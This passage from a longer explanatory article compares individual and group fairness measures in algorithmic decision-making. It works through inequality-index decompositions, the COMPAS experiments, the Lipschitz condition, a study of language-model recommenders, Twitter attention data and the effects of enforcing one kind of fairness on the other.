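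This happens because wrongful refusals lower the average benefit, which makes differences in benefit larger relative to that average. In an example from Speicher and colleagues' lecture slides, two rules each make four mistakes among eleven people. The index is 0.25 for the rule that wrongly refuses three people and wrongly approves one, and 0.12 for the rule that wrongly refuses one and wrongly approves three. A designer who minimizes the index may therefore lend more freely, even if this widens the gap between groups.

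### Reducing only the gap between groups

Most methods for making algorithms fair try to reduce differences between groups. Speicher and colleagues prove that this can increase total unfairness. Suppose we choose the rule with the lowest total among those that meet some standard of accuracy, breaking ties by the smallest between-group part. Any other rule that meets the standard and has a smaller between-group part must have a higher total, or we would have chosen it. Its within-group part must therefore be higher too. In the ten-person example, a designer who compared the two classifiers by the between-group part alone would pick the second, which has the higher total.

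The proof compares two ideal rules. A bank whose current rule is far from the lowest total may be able to reduce both parts at once, so it takes data to tell whether the conflict arises in practice.

Speicher and colleagues looked for it in COMPAS records of 5,786 defendants, with five features each. The favorable prediction was that a defendant would not reoffend within two years. They trained logistic regression models with a method by Zafar and colleagues that reduces the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. A false negative here is someone who would not reoffend but who the model predicts will. The method limits the statistical association between race and how far the model's mistakes lie from its decision boundary. They tightened this limit in steps of 5%, from the level of an unconstrained model down to zero, and averaged the results over ten random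 splits of the data into training and test sets.

As the between-group part fell, inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously. Total unfairness increased as the limit tightened from 80% to 60% of its original level, and at some settings, partly closing the racial gap made benefits more unequal overall than they were with no constraint. The total rose over only part of the range, and the result comes from one method and one data set, so the experiment shows that the conflict can occur but not that it is usual.

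### Why the between-group part looks small

In the same experiments, differences between groups made up little of the total. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the total reached about 0.6 at the strictest cutoffs, while the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01. These figures do not necessarily mean that group disparities are unimportant.

Economists have debated the same inference about incomes. In *Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions*, Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues (2005) cite a study of Malaysia in the 1970s that attributed only 15% of income inequality to differences between ethnic groups and advised the government to focus on inequality within them. Elbers and colleagues object with the example of an imaginary country of poor serfs and rich landlords, where incomes are at first equal within each group. Then luck changes individual incomes a little. The between-group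 share of inequality falls, although each group's average income is the same as before and the luckiest serf is still far poorer than the poorest landlord.

They argue that total inequality is an extreme benchmark, because the between-group part can equal it only if everyone within a group has the same income or each household is its own group. They instead divide the between-group part by the largest value it could have with the same incomes and the same number and sizes of groups. In South Africa, inequality between racial groups is 38% of total inequality but more than half of this maximum.

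The correction is larger for the 24 applicants. The between-group part is 0.0035, or 3% of the total. With two groups of twelve, it would be largest if all three people with a value of 2 were men and all three with a value of 0 were women. The group averages would then be 1.25 and 0.75 and the between-group part would be 0.031, so the actual figure is 11% of the maximum. Even the corrected figure does not show the 33-point gap in approval rates, half of which comes from base rates and is therefore not counted in the index.

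### A different idea of individual fairness

Speicher and colleagues call the total index "individual unfairness", but it does not measure whether a rule treats similar people similarly. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) accordingly lists entropy indices and the Lipschitz condition as separate definitions.

Suppose two men score 0.25, but only one would repay. The bank refuses both. They are at distance 0 and get the same treatment, so the Lipschitz condition holds, but the man who would repay has a benefit of 0 and the other has a benefit of 1. Now suppose the cutoff is 0.5, and one applicant scores 0.49 and would default while another scores 0.51 and would repay. Both get the right decision and have a benefit of 1, but the rule treats two nearly identical applicants in opposite ways.

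Speicher and colleagues regard the first kind of case as a weakness of the Lipschitz condition, which does not account for what people deserve. They point out that if every decision of a fair rule is reversed, the new rule still satisfies the condition, even if a court then releases exactly those defendants who will break the terms of their release. The four-person example is such a reversal. It satisfies the Lipschitz condition when distance is based on qualification, but its index is 0.5.

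Their alternative has its own drawback, since it relies on true outcomes that a bank never learns for the applicants it refuses.

The index is also anonymous, so it depends on how many people have each benefit and not on who they are. *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) describes research on a problem that such a measure can miss. Methods that pursue only accuracy and group fairness can produce many nearly equivalent models that disagree about individuals, so retraining the model with a different random seed may change a person's result. If retraining gives Ms. Young the loan and wrongly refuses Ms. Adams instead, the index stays the same.

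## What data show about how the two kinds of measure move together

Individual fairness could be a useful sign of group fairness even if it does not guarantee it. If models that do well on an individual measure usually also have small gaps between groups, a lender that does not know its applicants' race or sex could use that measure to choose between models. A correlation across models can support using the measure this way, but it cannot show that one kind of fairness guarantees the other.

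To illustrate the difference, suppose the bank with 24 applicants decides a share of applications by its cutoff and the rest by the lottery based on scores. The table shows how far three such mixtures exceed the Lipschitz limit of 0.5 on the difference between high and low scorers' chances.

| Share decided by cutoff | Excess over the Lipschitz limit | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 33 points |
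| 50% | 0.25 | 25 points |
| 0% | 0 | 17 points |

The excess and the gap are perfectly correlated, yet a gap of 17 points remains when the excess is zero. An analyst who had data only on mixtures with many cutoff decisions might wrongly infer that ending the violation would end the gap. To test the guarantee, an experiment has to include rules that are individually fair, or nearly so.

### Eight runs of a recommender system

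Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, compared measures of individual and group fairness in systems that recommend films, jobs or music. They asked four small open language models, all released in the second half of 2024, to suggest ten items to each user from the user's history. Each model received one prompt with three personal attributes of the user, such as gender, age and occupation, and one without them. This gave eight runs for each of three datasets, which had 620 users for films, 523 for jobs and 16,611 for music. Combining the three attributes divided these users into 12, 36 and 29 groups, respectively.

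Each user's list received a score between 0 and 1, which is higher if the list contains items the user later chose and ranks them near the top. Group fairness here means that the groups have similar average scores, and individual fairness means that all users have similar scores. This notion of individual fairness uses no similarity metric, so it is closer to equality of benefit than to the Lipschitz condition.

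Rampisela and colleagues ranked the eight runs from fairest to least fair by each measure. They compared the rankings with *Kendall's tau*:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Two rankings counted as equivalent if τ was at least 0.9. Eight runs form 28 pairs, so without ties, equivalent rankings can differ in the order of at most one pair. One such pair gives τ = (27 − 1)/28 ≈ 0.93, and two give (26 − 2)/28 ≈ 0.86.

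No individual measure met this standard consistently with any group measure. The closest match was with the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the group averages divided by their mean. Its τ with an individual measure ranged from 0.64 (five pairs of runs in the opposite order) to 0.79 (three pairs). *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) repeats the analysis and reports a range of 0.71 to 0.79. With so few runs, reversing the order of one pair is enough to move τ from 0.64 to 0.71.

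Rampisela and colleagues measured inequality in film runs with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same score and close to 1 if a few users have nearly everything. When the prompt included personal attributes, Llama-3.1-8B had a Gini of 0.226 between groups and 0.793 between individuals, while Ministral-8B had 0.275 and 0.736. Llama was therefore fairer than Ministral to groups but less fair to individuals.

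The measures matched better on which run was fairest. In each dataset, the run with the lowest Gini between individuals also had the lowest Gini between groups, and the same was true of the Atkinson index, another measure of inequality. Rampisela and colleagues suggest that a company without data on its users' attributes could use these individual measures to find the fairest model for groups. But the evidence comes from only three datasets, and the pattern did not always hold for the standard deviation.

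### What the recommender study can show about the implication

The fairest film run had a Gini of 0.130 between groups but 0.705 between individuals. Groups can be nearly equal while individuals are very unequal because good and bad scores average out within each group. Dividing users into more groups generally increased the inequality between groups, as expected from the decomposition of inequality. But inequality within groups stayed almost as high as inequality among all users.

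Most of the inequality between individuals came from users whose ten recommendations included nothing they later chose. These users have a score of zero. If they make up a share p of all users, and the Gini among the remaining users is G′, the Gini for everyone is

G = p + (1 − p) · G′.

The next table applies this formula to the run with the lowest Gini in each dataset.

| Dataset | Users with a score of zero | Gini, all users | Gini, users above zero | Gini, groups |
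|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 62.3% | 0.705 | 0.22 | 0.130 |
| Jobs | 93.5% | 0.947 | 0.18 | 0.740 |
| Music | 33.9% | 0.461 | 0.18 | 0.139 |

Among users with at least one successful recommendation, inequality was modest and similar in all three datasets. The large differences in the third column come almost entirely from how often the models failed. Ranking runs by this individual measure is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by accuracy, so any correlation between it and group fairness may mean only that more accurate runs also had more equal groups.

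Dividing by the mean strengthens this link. Suppose two groups have average scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and a better model adds 0.2 to every user's score. The difference between the groups is still 0.1, but the coefficient of variation falls from 0.33 to 0.14 because the mean rises. The Gini between individuals falls for the same reason. Rampisela and colleagues think this shared division by a mean may explain why the coefficient of variation matched the individual measures best.

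Unlike the Gini coefficient, the standard deviation is not divided by the mean, and it tended to rank the runs in the opposite order from the group measures. In the job data, Llama-3.1-8B with personal attributes was the least accurate run and found a suitable job for only 2.1% of users. Because nearly everyone scored zero, it had the lowest standard deviation between individuals of all eight runs (0.090), which made it the fairest to individuals by that measure. It was also the least fair by the Gini coefficient (0.985), because the few successes went to a handful of people.

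The job data also contain large disparities between groups, but chance could produce many of them. Half of the 36 groups had seven or fewer users. Even if every user in the best run had the same 6.5% chance of success, a group of seven would have a 62% chance of an average score of zero.

The lowest Gini coefficient between individuals in any run was 0.461, so no run came close to treating individuals equally. The study is therefore evidence that a system can be nearly fair to groups and very unfair to individuals. It does not test whether individual fairness guarantees group fairness, because that would require systems that are fair to individuals. Under this definition, the guarantee would hold trivially, as it does for equality of benefit.

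### Unequal attention on Twitter

Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) found a closer connection on Twitter in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*. They used data on about 174,600 American authors whose accounts had been matched to voter records. For each day of 2021, they counted the likes and retweets each author received and calculated two measures of inequality between individuals: the Gini index and the share of all likes and retweets that went to the top 1% of authors.

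They also calculated two measures of disparity between groups. One is the average distance of the group averages from their overall mean. The other compares only the extremes,

1 − (lowest group average / highest group average),

and so describes the worst case. They defined groups by gender, race, age and political view, or by two of these together.

On days when individuals were more unequal, groups usually were too. The rank correlation between individual inequality and the average group disparity reached 0.61 for groups defined by one attribute and 0.78 for groups defined by two. Correlations with the worst-case measure were weaker but mostly positive. For political view, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a company could use individual inequality as a proxy for average group disparities it cannot measure.

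They warn that the two kinds of measure don't always move together, and give an example with two groups of three people. One group has an average of 46.7 units of some resource and the other has 20. Swapping one person from each group can bring both averages to 33.3 while the Gini index stays at 0.25. If people instead share only with poorer members of their own group, the Gini index falls to 0.21 but the group averages do not change. The correlation on Twitter therefore depends on who gains attention when inequality rises or falls.

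A few very popular tweets could account for part of the correlation. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 authors each receive 10 likes per author, and the next day one author receives 20,000 extra likes. The Gini index rises from 0 to 0.5, and the average in that author's group rises from 10 to 30. Individual inequality and group disparity both increase, whichever group the author belongs to. A single author changes the average more in a smaller group, which may be one reason the correlations were higher for groups defined by two attributes. If popular tweets do explain the correlation, it is weak evidence about whether Twitter treated comparable authors alike.

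Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the natural popularity of some accounts from unfair treatment. They also observed day-to-day changes and did not intervene to reduce inequality. They recommend experiments in which some users see a changed version of the platform, to test whether such an intervention would narrow the gaps between groups.

### Enforcing group fairness and measuring individual fairness

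Experiments can avoid some of these problems by changing one kind of fairness and measuring the other. Zhou (2022), in *Group vs. Individual Algorithmic Fairness*, started with models that did not use the protected attribute. On real data, these models generally had the highest individual fairness, and further steps toward group fairness generally reduced it.

In Zhou's simulations, differences between the groups' averages led to a greater loss of individual fairness than differences in their spread. An example with bell-shaped scores suggests why. Suppose two groups have averages of 100 and 110 and the same standard deviation of 10. To accept half of each group, a college needs cutoffs of 100 and 110, so whether it accepts someone who scores between them depends on that person's group. Now suppose both averages are 100 but the standard deviations are 10 and 22.5. The earthmover distance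 between the groups is again about 10, but a single cutoff of 100 accepts half of each group.

This advantage depends on how many people the college accepts. To admit the top 10% of each group, the college would need cutoffs of about 113 and 129 when the groups have different spreads. That gap of about 16 points is larger than the 10-point gap when the groups have different averages. Zhou's result may therefore not hold for very selective decisions.

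These experiments measure how much group fairness disadvantages individuals. Testing whether individual fairness guarantees group fairness instead requires enforcing individual fairness and then measuring the gap between groups.

### Enforcing individual fairness and measuring group gaps

Such tests are harder to find than the size of the literature suggests. In their 2026 review, Benítez-Peña and colleagues searched for work that builds both kinds of fairness into a method or its evaluation, and they list 16 publications. The most common approach trains a model to minimize a sum of the form

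prediction error + λ_G · group unfairness + λ_I · individual unfairness,

where the weights λ_G and λ_I determine how much each kind of unfairness counts. Benítez-Peña and colleagues report that adjusting the weights often reveals settings in which both kinds of fairness improve. This shows that the two can be compatible, but the group term may be responsible for the smaller group gap. A direct test would set λ_G to zero, raise λ_I and see what happens to the gap.

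It also matters how an experiment measures individual fairness. *iFair* (2018) describes a method for transforming people's data so that similar people get similar predictions, and it evaluates the results with both individual and group measures. Its individual measure is a *consistency score*, which compares each person's prediction with those of the ten people whose features are most similar, leaving out protected attributes:

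consistency = 1 − average difference from the ten nearest neighbors.

A perfect consistency score of 1 does not rule out a group disparity. Suppose two groups live in separate neighborhoods and a bank measures similarity by address. If the bank approves everyone in one neighborhood and nobody in the other, each person gets the same decision as their ten nearest neighbors. Consistency is then 1, but the gap in approval rates is 100 percentage points.

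The example also contradicts the suggestion in the review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues that enforcing Lipschitz-like constraints can reduce group disparities when the groups occupy well-separated regions of the feature space. The earthmover theorem's guarantee is strongest when the groups are close together. The review also suggests, correctly, that if a disparity comes mainly from treating similar people inconsistently, consistent treatment can remove much of it.

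The review also lists accurate fairness, a method by Li, Wu and Su, as one in which individual fairness implies statistical parity. Under this method, the treatment of individuals must agree with their true outcomes. Such agreement alone cannot produce parity when base rates differ, as the example of the bank with perfect foresight shows.

The experiments by Jin and colleagues come closer to a direct test, because they limited only the total inequality of benefits. This limit had opposite effects on the group gaps in the census and COMPAS data. The experiments also used data on law students and on Dutch workers. In all four datasets, the minority group, or women where the comparison was by sex, had the higher false negative rate and the lower false positive rate.

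The gap can move in either direction partly because the method chooses among 201 cutoffs on a single score, and may switch between them at random. Among applicants who would repay, a bank might approve 10% of men and 5% of women at a high cutoff, 70% and 45% at a medium one, and 98% and 95% at a low one. As the cutoff falls, the gap grows from 5 points to 25 and then shrinks to 3. A limit on inequality that leads the bank to lower its cutoff could therefore widen or narrow the gap, depending on where the bank started.

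Speicher and colleagues found a similar lack of connection when they compared different types of classifier. Classifiers with nearly the same accuracy and total inequality had very different levels of inequality between groups, so a company comparing them by total inequality alone would have learned little about which was fairest to groups.

Both studies measured inequality of benefit, not whether similar people were treated similarly. The graduation forecasts by Hedman and colleagues are closer to the Lipschitz condition. In those forecasts, the mild version of the individual requirement left the gender gap unchanged.

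*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) examines whether a randomized classifier that is fair to individuals can also be fair to groups. Randomizing the cutoff can make a classifier individually fair. If a bank draws one cutoff for everyone, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, each applicant's chance of a loan equals their score. For the 24 applicants, this is the same lottery as before, with its gap of 17 points. The paper's extension to several groups gives each group its own distribution of cutoffs, which offers a way to equalize the rates. But if the distributions differ, a man and a woman with the same score can have different chances, so the equal rates would come from the separate distributions and not from individual fairness.

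### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies define individual fairness differently. Ghosh and colleagues and Rampisela and colleagues ask whether everyone gets the same amount, Jin and colleagues ask whether people get what they deserve given their outcomes, and Zhou asks whether similar people get similar treatment. These standards can rank the same two rules in opposite orders.

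In the bank example, replacing the cutoff with the lottery improves both individual and group fairness if the Lipschitz condition is the individual standard. But the lottery makes nine wrong decisions on average instead of six, which raises the inequality index of benefits from 0.125 to about 0.19. By that index, the lottery is less fair to individuals, though it is still fairer to groups. An analyst could therefore report a positive or a negative relationship from the same 24 applicants, depending on which individual measure they used.

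The choice of group measure matters too, particularly when there are more than two groups. Bian and You trained five kinds of model, two of them designed to be fair, on five datasets about promotion, credit, income and reoffending. They compared several versions of each group measure with the models' performance and with the change in performance after altering the data. The alteration, taken from earlier work, changes people's protected attributes, much as the flip test does. Bian and You did not correlate individual measures with group measures.

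The correlations with this change in performance depended on the version of the group measure. For example, suppose a bank approves 50% of a privileged group, and 70% and 30% of two other groups of equal size. Pooling the other two groups gives a rate of 50% and no gap, but comparing each of them with the privileged group gives an average gap of 20 points. Two studies that report a correlation with statistical parity could therefore be measuring different things.

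A change in performance is also only a rough guide to how a model treats individuals. If changing everyone's recorded sex fixes one mistake but introduces another, accuracy stays the same even though two people's results have changed.

These correlations come from a small and narrow set of systems, which limits how far they apply. If two rankings of eight runs were unrelated, τ would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.29, so moderate values can easily arise by chance. The eight runs of Rampisela and colleagues were also not fully independent, since they came from only four models and the two prompts usually gave similar results. Ghosh and colleagues had daily observations for a year, but all of them came from Twitter. A pattern in how one platform changed from day to day may not hold between two different recommendation systems, which is the comparison a company would need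 when choosing one.
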